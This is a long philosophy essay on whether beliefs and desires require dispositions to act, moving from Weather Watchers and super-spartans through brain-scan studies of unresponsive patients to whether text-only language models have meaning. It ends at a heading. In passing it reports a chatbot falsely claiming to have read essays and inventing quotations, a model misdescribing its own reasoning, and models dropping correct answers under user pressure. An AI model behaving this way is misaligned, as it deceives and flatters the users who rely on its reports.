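The historian could bet on her belief about Caesar, even if she never acts on it. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson described thinkers who cannot act at all. His Weather Watchers are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they understand that they live in a world of objects in space. One of them might see clouds in the west, expect rain by evening and hope that it holds off. But they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour, and nobody could observe any effect of their thoughts. Strawson adds that they aren't even disposed to behave in any way.

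Strawson argued against a view he called "neobehaviourism". Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, explains that neobehaviourists treat desires as inseparable from dispositions to act in public, which excludes mental acts such as doing sums in one's head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is of this kind. On this theory, if Nora desires tea, it is because she is disposed to get some, and her pleasure at the thought of tea is only a side effect.

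The argument has four premises.

1. If neobehaviourism is true, nothing can want or believe anything unless it is disposed to behave in some way.
2. There could be creatures like the Weather Watchers.
3. They would want and believe things about the weather.
4. They would have no disposition to behave.

It follows that neobehaviourism is false. The creatures in the argument need only be possible, because neobehaviourism is a theory of what wanting *is*, and such a theory has to hold for any creature that could want something. Someone who claims only that all actual believers are disposed to act can ignore the argument, as Papineau ignored Swampman, but a neobehaviourist has to reject one of its premises.

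### Pain that nobody shows

Hilary Putnam had already used a similar case against a stricter doctrine. Logical behaviourists held that talk about minds translates into talk about actual and possible behaviour, or at least that the meanings of mental words guarantee some connection between the two. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) imagined "super-spartans", adults who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when they are in pain, and who mention their pains only in calm and pleasant voices. In a later version, they have stopped mentioning pain and pretend not to know the word. One of these super-super-spartans may silently think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and then that screaming would disgrace his family. Putnam concluded that no statement about behaviour follows from the statement that someone is in pain, not even a statement about what people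 in pain normally do.

This is a good objection to the view that creatures in pain must show it, but a much weaker one to a theory of dispositions, because a man who has to stop himself from screaming is disposed to scream. His disposition is masked, like the fragility of a glass packed in foam. If people packed every glass in foam, no glass would ever break, but all of them would still be fragile. Putnam even describes how the mask could be removed. If somebody converted a super-spartan to our way of life, he would begin to show pain in the usual ways, and he might report that the pains were no worse than before.

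Putnam also argued from an analogy with polio, which doesn't depend on spartans. Doctors knew polio by its symptoms before they found the virus. Afterwards they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. So polio is what normally causes the symptoms, and Putnam thought that pain is likewise what normally causes groans. He is surely right that a cause isn't its effects. But biologists can describe a virus's structure without mentioning any symptoms, and whether pain or belief has a comparable structure is an open question. Functionalists can agree that a belief causes behaviour and still define it partly by its effects.

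### Giving a Weather Watcher limbs

The Weather Watchers have no disposition to act that could be suppressed. A defender of the action-based theory can still say that if a Weather Watcher had arms, it would put up an umbrella when it wanted to stay dry, and that it therefore already has the disposition.

Strawson answered by limiting what can trigger a disposition. As Milligan reports it, the trigger can't include turning the thing into an agent. Without this limit, Milligan says, a pile of the chemicals in his body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if somebody arranged it into a person like him. So the Weather Watchers lack the disposition to put up umbrellas, rather than having one that is masked. At most they have a disposition to *acquire* dispositions to act. Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, apparently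 thought this distinction a quibble. Milligan replies that people rely on it whenever they judge character, since a man with murderous dispositions is wicked, while a man who might acquire them is at worst weak.

Milligan's second limit is that the trigger can't include a change in what the agent thinks desirable or in which acts the agent thinks would work. The first part is sensible. Gandhi would perhaps have tried to kill people if he had come to think it a good idea, but he had no disposition to mass murder. The second part looks too strict. A thirsty man who doesn't know where the tap is will turn it on as soon as he finds out, and that readiness is a large part of being thirsty. He may not yet be disposed to turn that particular tap, but he is disposed to do whatever he comes to think will get him water.

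Milligan's own example of a desire without any disposition to act is a man whose friend has a theory that a strange substance on a distant planet is H2O. The man doesn't care about the planet, but for his friend's sake he sincerely hopes that the substance is H2O. Nothing he does could make it so. This is a convincing case of wanting something without being disposed to bring it about, but a less convincing case of wanting without any dispositions at all, because he would presumably be glad to hear that his friend was right.

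Would limbs reveal a disposition that a Weather Watcher already has, or create a new one? It depends on how somebody attaches them. Suppose engineers build a motorised awning over one and wire it to open whenever the creature is in the state that it is in when it hopes to stay dry. The new tendency is then the engineers' work, since they could just as easily have wired the awning to close. But suppose they connect the motor to some arbitrary part of its nervous system, and the creature finds out by trial and error how to open the awning when it wants shelter. In that case its wish explains which way the awning moves, and it is natural to say that the creature was ready to act all along and lacked only the means. (A similar question arises when someone connects a language model to tools that it previously ran without.)

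Strawson can stipulate that his creatures could never learn to do this. They would then lack the disposition on any reasonable account, and an action-based theorist would have to say that they want nothing. That is hard to believe of creatures that dread hail, watch a storm approach and feel relieved when it passes.

### What a state usually does

Another way to save the link with behaviour is to look beyond the individual. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), the functionalist David Lewis considered a madman whose pain doesn't fit the usual functionalist definition. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes this man's pain, and the pain makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He has no inclination to get rid of it. Lewis held that the man is still in pain, because he is in the state that plays the role of pain in people generally.

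We then have to decide which population to look at, and Lewis gave four considerations. It should preferably be our own, since "pain" is our word. The individual should belong to it and not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species.

Lewis's proposal works well for one person who can't act but belongs to a population that can. It helps much less with a whole species that can't act. No Weather Watcher has ever done anything, so no state of theirs typically leads to action among Weather Watchers, and they have no human brain states, so we can't count them as part of our own population. The proposal applies more easily to the super-super-spartans, because Putnam allows that they may have human brains, in which case they could be in the same state that makes other people scream.

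Lewis also allowed for effects other than behaviour. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he wrote that part of the causal role of pain is to make people judge that they are in pain and to let them recognize it when it recurs. Super-super-spartans do both. A Weather Watcher's dread of hail may also have a typical role of this kind, but in that case behaviour isn't what makes the state dread.

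In *Of Mice and Madmen*, Edward Elliott finds a deeper problem with relying on what is typical. Roughly, one can swap the states that particular individuals are in without changing what is typical of the population. For example, we could define "zonked" so that Ann is zonked when she is enjoying jazz, and anyone else is zonked when they are in the brain state that usually makes people wince. Being zonked still typically leads to wincing, because Ann is one exception among millions. So being zonked seems to qualify as pain, which would mean that Ann is in pain whenever she enjoys jazz. Elliott thinks that the same trick would let us credit anyone with any consistent set of beliefs and desires, though he doesn't offer this as a reason to give up functionalism. Being zonked isn't a genuine kind of state, but if Lewis's theory excludes it on those grounds, the theory depends on a prior account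 of which states are genuine, and that account has to apply to creatures as different as the madman and his neighbours.

### When only thinking is left

The simplest reply to Strawson is to stop requiring behaviour. Schwitzgebel points out that both imaginary peoples keep the inner dispositions that go with belief. A Weather Watcher who believes that rain is coming will be surprised by a dry evening and will infer that the ground will be muddy tomorrow. If it had none of these dispositions, he says, there would be no reason to regard it as believing anything. He adds that both peoples have a good excuse for not acting, because the spartans have a contrary interest and the Weather Watchers are incapable. The excuse works for the spartans, but incapacity excuses a failure to act only if we already have reason to attribute the belief. A stone can't fetch an umbrella either, and that gives us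 no reason to think it believes rain is coming. For the Weather Watchers, the inner dispositions have to supply that reason.

Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that desire isn't a disposition to act. Strawson held that wanting is more closely connected with pleasure and displeasure than with action, but Roughley thinks he should have separated desire from these too. Roughley imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. They still set standards for the weather, in thoughts of the form "Let it be the case that it stays dry", and note whether the weather meets them. If we can imagine desire without action, he argues, we can imagine it without pleasure by the same method. Strawson's answer is weak, since he has only a "sense" that such creatures don't desire anything.

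But noting whether the weather meets a standard is a further thought. Suppose a creature thinks "let it stay dry" but has no tendency to notice rain, expect anything, or regard one sort of evening as what it had in mind. It is hard to see what makes this a wish for dry weather rather than rain. Roughley accepts part of this, since he says belief is the one capacity the Weather Watchers can't lose.

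Strawson would appeal to experience at this point. He holds that only a being capable of experience can have any mental properties, though he admits that he is stating an intuition, not arguing for it. A machine with a round hole and a square hole can sort discs from squares, but nobody is tempted to say it has a mind. Strawson still needs dispositions, however, because he counts a Weather Watcher in a dreamless sleep as a mental being on the grounds that it could have experiences "given appropriate stimulation". He admits that this raises the question of what it is capable of given *what*, and his critics face the same question about limbs.

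The two imaginary cases therefore divide the theories differently.

| Theory | Super-super-spartans: disposition masked | Weather Watchers: disposition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Logical behaviourism | Fails | Fails |
| Wanting is being disposed to act | Survives | Fails |
| Success semantics | Survives | Fails, because there are no actions to succeed |
| Lewis's typical roles | Survives | Survives only if the role can consist of inner effects |
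| James's leading | Survives | Survives for things that come to the thinker |
| Schwitzgebel's mixed dispositions | Survives | Survives |

James's account handles this case fairly well. A Weather Watcher can't sail to India, but its thought of rain can still lead to an encounter with rain, because the rain comes to it. Its thoughts about distant places, which it can't encounter this way, would have to rely on the looser kinds of connection James allows.

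### Are these creatures possible?

Some critics will doubt that the stories make sense. Strawson gives his creatures a conception of objects in space, and one might think that nobody could acquire this without moving about. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein reported an experiment with pairs of kittens that had spent their first weeks in the dark. One kitten walked round inside a striped drum, and a harness transferred its movements to the other, which sat in a gondola, so both saw much the same stripes going past. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid an apparent drop, while those that were carried did neither.

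This is evidence that moving helps animals learn to use their eyes. But putting out a paw is itself behaviour, so the experiment tested whether the kittens could guide their movements by sight, not whether they saw objects in space. The passengers also caught up after two days of running about in the light, so they may have lacked only practice with their paws.

Logical behaviourists also objected that nobody could tell a super-super-spartan from someone who really felt nothing. Putnam replied that behaviour could not distinguish them, but other evidence might. He imagined that scientists discover "V-waves" coming from human brains and find a simple way of decoding them into people's unspoken thoughts. If the same method turned the spartans' V-waves into coherent English, it would be ridiculous to attribute the result to chance. He pointed out that we believe there is cadmium in the sun because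 of certain lines in sunlight, although nobody has gone there to heat a sample. He allowed that later evidence could overturn the conclusion that the V-waves expressed the spartans' thoughts. Scientists might discover "W-waves" and decode them to find the spartans gloating that the V-waves had fooled everybody.

### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors have faced a milder version of Putnam's problem for decades. In 1947 an anaesthetist, Scott Smith, let colleagues give him two and a half times the dose of a curare drug needed to stop his breathing. They ventilated him while he lay unable to move any muscle. Afterwards he reported that he had been conscious throughout, and he accurately described what people had done and said around him. His report is very hard to reconcile with the view of some early behaviourists that thinking consists of tiny movements of the speech muscles. A theory of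 dispositions can easily accommodate it, because curare blocks signals between nerve and muscle, which makes it a nearly pure mask for dispositions to act.

Smith could tell his colleagues about it when the drug wore off, but many people with severe brain injuries never become able to communicate again. A patient in a vegetative state wakes and sleeps but shows no sign of awareness. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had met the criteria for this diagnosis five months after a road accident. They placed her in a scanner that tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain and asked her to imagine, for 30 seconds at a time, either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. When they mentioned tennis, activity rose in her supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. When they mentioned the house, it rose in regions that people use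 to navigate. The researchers couldn't distinguish her responses from those of healthy volunteers.

Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically, without her understanding or deciding anything. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted for the whole 30 seconds, until they told her to rest, whereas automatic responses to words fade quickly. They also found no such sustained activity when a healthy volunteer heard sentences that merely mentioned tennis. Their conclusion is still an inference from one patient's brain activity, much as Putnam's was from V-waves, but the automatic explanation would require a reflex that continues until the patient is told to rest.

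Martin Monti and colleagues extended the method in 2010. They tested 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège, of whom 23 had been diagnosed as vegetative and 31 as minimally conscious, meaning they showed slight or inconsistent signs of awareness. Five of the 54 could change their brain activity on request, including four diagnosed as vegetative. Closer bedside examination then found some sign of awareness in three of the five. The researchers also asked one man questions, which he was to answer by imagining tennis for one answer and his house or a familiar street for the other. The questions were about matters such as his father's name, and the people analysing the scans didn't know the answers. His scans matched the right answer for five of the six questions. On the sixth he produced hardly any activity, so he gave no answer rather than a wrong one.

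For a theory of content, this man is more interesting than the woman who imagined tennis. For him, imagining tennis meant "yes" only because of an arrangement he had just heard about. To answer, he had to understand the question, remember his father's name, and choose what to imagine, which a trigger linking one sound with one response couldn't do.

Yelena Bodien and colleagues published the largest study of the question in 2024, with data from 353 adults at six centres. Researchers asked the patients to carry out mental tasks, such as imagining a movement, while recording their brain activity with a scanner, scalp electrodes, or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to spoken commands, 60 (25%) followed the commands covertly. Of the other 112, who could follow commands visibly, only 43 (38%) passed the same kind of test. The tests therefore miss most patients who are known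 to be able to follow commands. Patients fall asleep, lose track or can't concentrate for long enough. A failed test is very weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands, and the true figure among unresponsive patients could be well above 25%. However, specialist centres had chosen these patients for study, so the 25% may not hold in every hospital ward.

Some patients who seem unresponsive may also be making movements too small for anyone at the bedside to see. In 2025 Sima Mofakham and colleagues described a computer program that tracks tiny movements of the skin on the face. They tested it on 37 patients in a coma after recent brain injuries. The program detected patients opening their eyes on command about four days before their doctors noticed any response.

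### What the patients still have

These studies are excellent evidence that people can think without moving. But the patients differ from Strawson's Weather Watchers in two important ways, though some writers take the studies to show that the Weather Watchers could think too.

The patients are disposed to act. Imagining tennis for 30 seconds because someone asked, and stopping at the word "rest", is something a person *does*, even if Strawson's neobehaviourists wouldn't count it as behaviour. Milligan says paralysis is frustrating partly because the person has dispositions that never lead to action. The method can detect only patients who are ready to do as people ask, so it can't distinguish a patient who has a rich mental life but lacks this readiness from one who has no mental life at all.

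In 2022, Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues reported on their work with a man who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. He had lost even the eye movements he used to communicate with. Surgeons implanted two small arrays of electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement, and he learned to raise or lower the pitch of a tone by changing the activity there. He used this to choose letters, at roughly one a minute. His requests included soup, music, and having the head of his bed raised. His case is a real counterpart to that of the Weather Watcher who learned to open an awning. Nobody had wired his wish for soup to any particular word, so it is reasonable to say that he was disposed to ask for it before he had the electrodes, and that his disease had masked the disposition.

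These patients have also all acted in the past. The woman in Owen's study had spent 23 years walking through houses. Millikan, who thinks that states get their content from what they have done before, can explain how her states have content, and so can Lewis, who can point to what the same states do in other people. Children with severe muscle weakness from birth come a little closer to the Weather Watchers. Many of them learn to talk and reason well without ever having crawled or walked. But they speak, choose where to look, and usually move their hands a little, which is enough action for any of these theories. No patient on record has had a human mind and never moved on purpose.

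The nearest real cases to people with no disposition to act are patients who can move but don't. In 1983 Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who'd had a stroke affecting the inner surface of her frontal lobe. She wasn't paralysed, but she lay in bed, hardly moved and didn't speak. After about a month she had recovered enough to explain that she had been able to follow what people said to her, but hadn't replied because she had "nothing to say". She said her mind had been empty and nothing had mattered to her.

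If her memory is right, she understood sentences while having almost no inclination to act on them. That supports Schwitzgebel against anyone who ties thinking tightly to action. She doesn't sound much like a Weather Watcher, though, because the Weather Watchers care a great deal about the weather. She seems to have lost her wishes and most of her own thoughts along with her readiness to act.

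## Language models that only produce text

The woman in Damasio and Van Hoesen's report could follow what people said to her but had nothing to say in reply, whereas a text-only language model replies to almost anything. But it only produces text. It can't fetch a beer or sail to India, and unlike a Weather Watcher, it doesn't perceive rain.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains how such a model works. A program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, a large web of simple units joined by adjustable connections, takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. During training, an automatic procedure compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and adjusts the connections to make that token more probable. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities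 of its steps:

P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat, after "the") × P(sat, after "the cat")

To produce text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs the network again on the result.

Most developers then train the model further using human feedback. People compare answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further adjustments to the model. After training, the model's connection strengths normally stay fixed. Its outputs can then affect only the people who read them and the tokens it produces next. Many current systems also take in images or act through tools, but a model that does neither is a harder case for theories that explain content by action.

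### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system could not learn meaning from text alone. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells their thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts in and answers one of the islanders much as the other would have. The islander refers to coconuts when she telegraphs about them, but Bender and Koller held that the octopus does not, because nothing connects its signals with the fruit.

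In the original story, a bear later attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here. Present-day language models answer such questions sensibly, so the story no longer works as a prediction about what text can teach. It may still be right about reference, because a model could produce a useful answer about bears from patterns in what people have written about them.

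Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that people often refer to things they have never met. Most people have had no contact with enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that goes back to people who handled it. A language model is one more link in the chain. This is a good answer for uranium but a weaker one for language as a whole. Somebody who has never seen uranium can make sense of what she hears about it by drawing on the metal, dust and warning signs she has seen, whereas the octopus has to learn every word at second hand.

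Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that recordings from other senses would solve the problem. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network would have far more information than a text-only model about how things look and how they respond when handled, but it would still be learning from records of people's interactions with the world. If the octopus's problem is a lack of contact with things, recordings wouldn't solve it. If the problem is only a lack of information, text already provides some of what is missing.

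### Maps inside the model

Researchers have looked inside language models for structures that match the world. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared several models' internal activity for colour words with a chart of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to cause similar activity, though the match was modest. In 2023 Gurnee and Tegmark found that a simple program could estimate a place's location or an event's date from a model's activity alone. In the space of possible activity, later events lay further along certain directions than earlier ones.

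Williams asks whether such matches could give a model's states content. Suppose we pair each internal state *s* with a thing *f(s)*. The pairing is a structural correspondence if, whenever two states *a* and *b* stand in some relation R, *f(a)* and *f(b)* stand in a corresponding relation S. R and S can be different kinds of relation. For example, nearness between patterns of activity can correspond to similarity between colours, much as nearness on a map corresponds to nearness on the ground.

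Correspondences of this kind are too easy to find. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but nobody would conclude that the frog was thinking about asteroids. This old problem with resemblance also affects research on neural networks. Some researchers had reported that large models trained on different kinds of data come to share an internal structure. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that chance matches become more numerous as networks grow. When Gröger's team corrected for chance, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some local ones remained.

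Williams therefore requires the system to *exploit* the correspondence, which involves two conditions. First, the system's later processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. If the shades of someone's neurons happened to match the heights of local hills, the match would be irrelevant, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's shade. Second, the match must help explain why the system succeeds at something. For example, a rat's brain contains cells that fire in particular places, and the connections between these cells match the layout of those places. If the rat uses the connections to plan a route home, the match helps explain why it gets there, so it is reasonable to say that the connections represent the layout.

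There is fair evidence that language models meet the first condition. Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that some models answer questions about capitals by adding a vector, or list of numbers, to their internal activity. They took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing other countries. The model then tended to answer "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often made the right city more probable without making it the model's answer.

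Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it produced "Austin". Between the activity for Dallas and that for Austin, they found activity that they associated with Texas. When they replaced this with the activity for California, the model produced "Sacramento". So the answer depended on an intermediate step and was not simply stored as the usual continuation of those words.

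This leaves open what the intermediate step represents. People write "Texas" near "Austin" because Austin is the capital of Texas, so a structure that matches the geography will also match the statistics of the words. The match with the geography could be a side effect of matching those statistics. Lindsey's team found that some internal activity, such as the activity for smallness, was the same whether the prompt was in English, French or Chinese. This is evidence that the activity doesn't represent one particular word, but it could still represent a pattern of use that the three languages share.

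Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a language model relies on its internal structure matching the world or matching word statistics. Australia's capital is Canberra, but people probably mention Australia more often with Sydney. Researchers could adjust a model's internal structure to fit either the true capitals or the most common pairings more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues ran part of such a test in 2023. They pushed the models' internal activity for city names towards or away from the cities' real coordinates, and asked the models which country each city was in. Pushing the activity away made the answers much worse, and pushing it closer made them slightly better. But Chen's team didn't try the corresponding change for word statistics, so we can't tell from their result which match the models were using.

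The board game Othello provides a clearer case. Researchers trained a network only on written records of moves, and it developed an internal record of which squares each player held. When they altered that record, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board. Plausibly, the network predicts well because its internal record matches the board. A sceptic can still object that the network would have been the same if the symbols had recorded moves in a different game with the same structure. This is the same problem as in the case of Rex and Tibbles, and the match alone doesn't solve it.

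### What counts as success

Williams's second condition depends on what the model is supposed to do. A rat's route succeeds if it ends at the food. A text-only model takes in and produces only text, so it may seem that it can succeed only at producing text.

Williams looks for the answer in the model's training. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who defines a behaviour's success as whatever outcome helped make that behaviour persist. By this standard, a frog that swallows a pellet has failed, because its habit of snapping persisted by catching flies. Shea holds that learning from feedback can set such standards, as evolution can. In next-token training, the feedback depends only on which token came next, so if the most likely continuation of a sentence is false, the training favours the falsehood. When people rate the answers, however, they often mark an answer down *because* it is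 false. Williams concludes that human feedback can give a model the task of answering truly, even though its inputs and outputs are still text. Coelho Mollo and Millière had reached a similar conclusion. They hold that a model trained on human ratings misrepresents when it produces a falsehood, because it has failed to perform a function it acquired. The model needn't be very accurate to have that function, just as an animal that often flees from nothing can still have an alarm for predators.

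Williams imagines that the capital of Poland has moved to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model with no further training would still produce "Warsaw". Williams compares two descriptions of the model's task, but it could also be described as producing answers that raters approve of.

| If the model's task is to… | "Warsaw" is | "Kraków" is |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the likeliest next words | A success | A failure |
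| Win the approval of raters who haven't heard | A success | A failure |
| Answer truly | A failure | A success |

The middle row is a problem for Williams because the truth of an answer affects a model's training only if it affects the raters, whereas a fly feeds a frog whatever anyone believes about it. If the raters all believed that the capital was still Warsaw, they would reward "Warsaw". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite evidence that raters without expert knowledge often prefer a convincing answer that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects the user. So the training may have favoured answers that are true or answers that seem true to raters, and the same ratings could fit both. Williams can reply that raters mostly approve of true answers because they know or check the facts, in which case the facts do help explain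 why the model answers as it does. This reply is good for questions about capital cities but poor for questions on which the raters could only guess.

Another objection, from Grindrod (2024) in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, is that GPT-3 could already write impressive text before it was trained on ratings. It would be odd if a relatively minor adjustment gave its states content about the world when they had none before. But a brief process can change what something is for without much changing how well it works, and Williams's view doesn't depend entirely on ratings. Williams points out that a model with only next-token training might use real geography to predict text. For instance, to continue an essay by a student who is bad at geography, it might start from where the cities actually are and then introduce errors. It would ultimately succeed by predicting the student's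 words, but a match between its states and the cities' actual locations would help explain that success.

Neither Williams nor Coelho Mollo and Millière need to assume that the model understands anything, since cells in the visual system can represent edges without understanding what an edge is. However, the explanation relies on raters who already have beliefs, so it can account for how content spread to a new kind of system but not for how content first arose.

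### Words without intentions

A sentence can be about Warsaw even if nothing inside the system that produced it is about Warsaw. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's sentences are about anything. They argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if somebody produces them with the right intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

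Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita says this because she sees something in the window and takes it for a flying mammal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will take her to mean the cricket bat, but most people would agree that what she said was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that her intention determines which kind of bat the word stood for. They reach the same conclusion about pronouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If no speaker meant a particular one of these readings, they think, the sentence has no definite meaning.

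This seems to show at most that *ambiguous* sentences need intentions. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect the speaker with one of them. They don't require her to think about conventions as she speaks, because an intention can be implicit, in which case it amounts to a concept's role in producing her words. If Sita's concept of the flying mammal led her to say "bat", she intended the flying mammal.

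They give several reasons to think that models lack even this. Tokens are often fragments of words, chosen for efficiency, not meaning. A model picks its next token partly at random, and may contradict itself when it answers the same question twice. They also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, but that is true only at the start of processing. Grindrod and Schüle both explain that later stages modify each vector according to the surrounding words, so "play" in "the children play" gets a different vector from "play" in "theatrical play". This is why models usually handle the two kinds of bat without difficulty. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count an internal state's role in producing words as an intention, so the activity that led from Dallas through Texas to Austin also looks like a candidate. They would answer that nothing makes this activity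 about Texas, but then they must answer Williams's question before they can reach their conclusion.

Their last argument supports that answer. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but whose words stand for very different things. If the statistics of its texts were also the same, a model trained on them would end up with the same connections and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that what the words mean makes no difference to the model. The argument is effective against anyone who thinks that the statistics fix what the words refer to, but not against those who appeal to history, because the two models would have learned from people who were talking about different things.

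Stone and Stojnić argue against the claim that words need intentions behind them to have meaning. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake. The word "bat" still means *bat*, although the speaker didn't intend to use it. In another example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then gives a patient a test at four, it would be strange to tell her that the message had no meaning. These examples show that a word can mean something its speaker didn't have in mind. But both speakers intended to use English, so the examples don't show that words can have meaning without any intentions behind them.

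Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots must assume that the outputs have meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent, and gave it links to them. It called the first one "a stunning piece", although it had not retrieved the text. When she asked whether it was reading the essays, it presented lines she had never written as quotations from them. A critic would naturally complain that these statements were false, but they could be false only if they were meaningful claims about her essays.

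Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold instead that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions a bat, the reader assumes that "bat" refers to the animal because otherwise the answer would be useless. Readers can learn things in this way, just as they could if an ant happened to trace a true sentence in the sand. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the related tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. But the ant is a poor comparison, because its trail could answer someone's question only by an extraordinary accident, whereas a model answers thousands of questions in a row and can do so because of what people have meant by the same words.

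Grindrod builds two replies on this connection with earlier speakers. One draws on Gareth Evans's distinction between the producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal with the thing itself and add to what the community knows about it. Consumers only pick up that information and pass it on, as everyone now does with Aristotle, but they still refer to him when they use his name. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. On this view, the octopus depends entirely on the islanders for its connection with coconuts, as the octopus story suggests, but its word can still refer to them. Grindrod has to drop Evans's requirement that a consumer intend to join in the practice of using the name.

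His other reply uses Millikan's theory of function. According to Millikan, a word survives because speakers and hearers both benefit from using it in a certain way, and this history gives each new use its function, whatever is in the speaker's mind. Selection acts on words, not on models. Grindrod claims that training makes a model sensitive to the reasons why people have used a word, so the word's function helps explain why the model produces it. The function has nothing to do with the ant's trail, and he thinks it also doesn't explain the output of a very simple program that only looks up which word most often follows the last one. His view of the program seems too strict. It produces "York" after "New" because people have so often wanted to talk about New York, so the word's function does play some part. The program probably differs from a large model only in degree.

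Grindrod argues that the words a model produces can have meaning, but he doubts that models have contentful mental states. If he is right, a model that produces "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" has produced a true sentence about Warsaw without believing it.

### Going on, accepting and rejecting

For Hume, a thought was general if the thinker was ready to bring further cases to mind. Language models do very well on a verbal version of this test. If a user types that all triangles have three equal angles, a current model will usually reply with a counterexample. Each token a model produces becomes part of its input, so one statement leads to the next. Many developers now train models to write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets the models keep track of intermediate steps, much as people use pencil and paper for long sums.

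A model's written account of its reasoning isn't always accurate. Lindsey's team had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. Inside the network, one process estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. This mismatch is a problem for a theory that determines the content of a thinker's mental states by what the thinker is disposed to say in explanation, although people also misdescribe how they think, and the model's sum was right.

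The more general difficulty is that inferences connect sentences only with other sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this may be enough for "and", whose meaning seems to lie wholly in the inferences it permits. Hattiangadi and Schoubye disagree. Two switches wired in series follow the same pattern as "and", because the lamp lights only if both are on, but nobody thinks the wiring means *and*. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if the things it joins can be true or false. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a readiness to infer can't give a state content, even if it helps settle which content the state has.

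James also expected someone who was thinking of tigers to reject a jaguar. A text-only model can't perceive a jaguar, but if given the description "a large spotted cat from Brazil", it will correctly reject the suggestion that this is a tiger. It can do so only because someone else has looked at the animal and described it. The model is like an expert who has never left the library and advises by letter. Such an expert could know a great deal about tigers, but she would depend completely on her correspondents to observe accurately and report honestly.

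A disposition to accept correction would support the claim that a model has real mental content, as it did in the example of the wrong umbrella. Models do revise their answers when users object, but Stone and Stojnić mention research in which many models gave up correct answers when challenged. A model that changes "Canberra" to "Sydney" under pressure is responding to the objection rather than to any fact about Australia. People also give way to overbearing teachers, but a person can usually go and check the answer.

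### A fringe of coming words

The part of James's fringe that steers the next words can serve as a test here, but the felt part can't, because nobody knows how to find out whether a language model feels anything. Lindsey's team gave their model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, they found activity for the word "rabbit", and the line then ended with that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

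This closely resembles the intention to speak that James described, and it is evidence that a model trained on one token at a time can prepare for a word several steps ahead. But the model was preparing for the *word* "rabbit". James's uncomprehending reader had the same kind of expectations, and next-token training teaches them. The model's preparation shows that it is directed at a later word, but does not show that it is directed at anything outside the text.

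### When a reader acts

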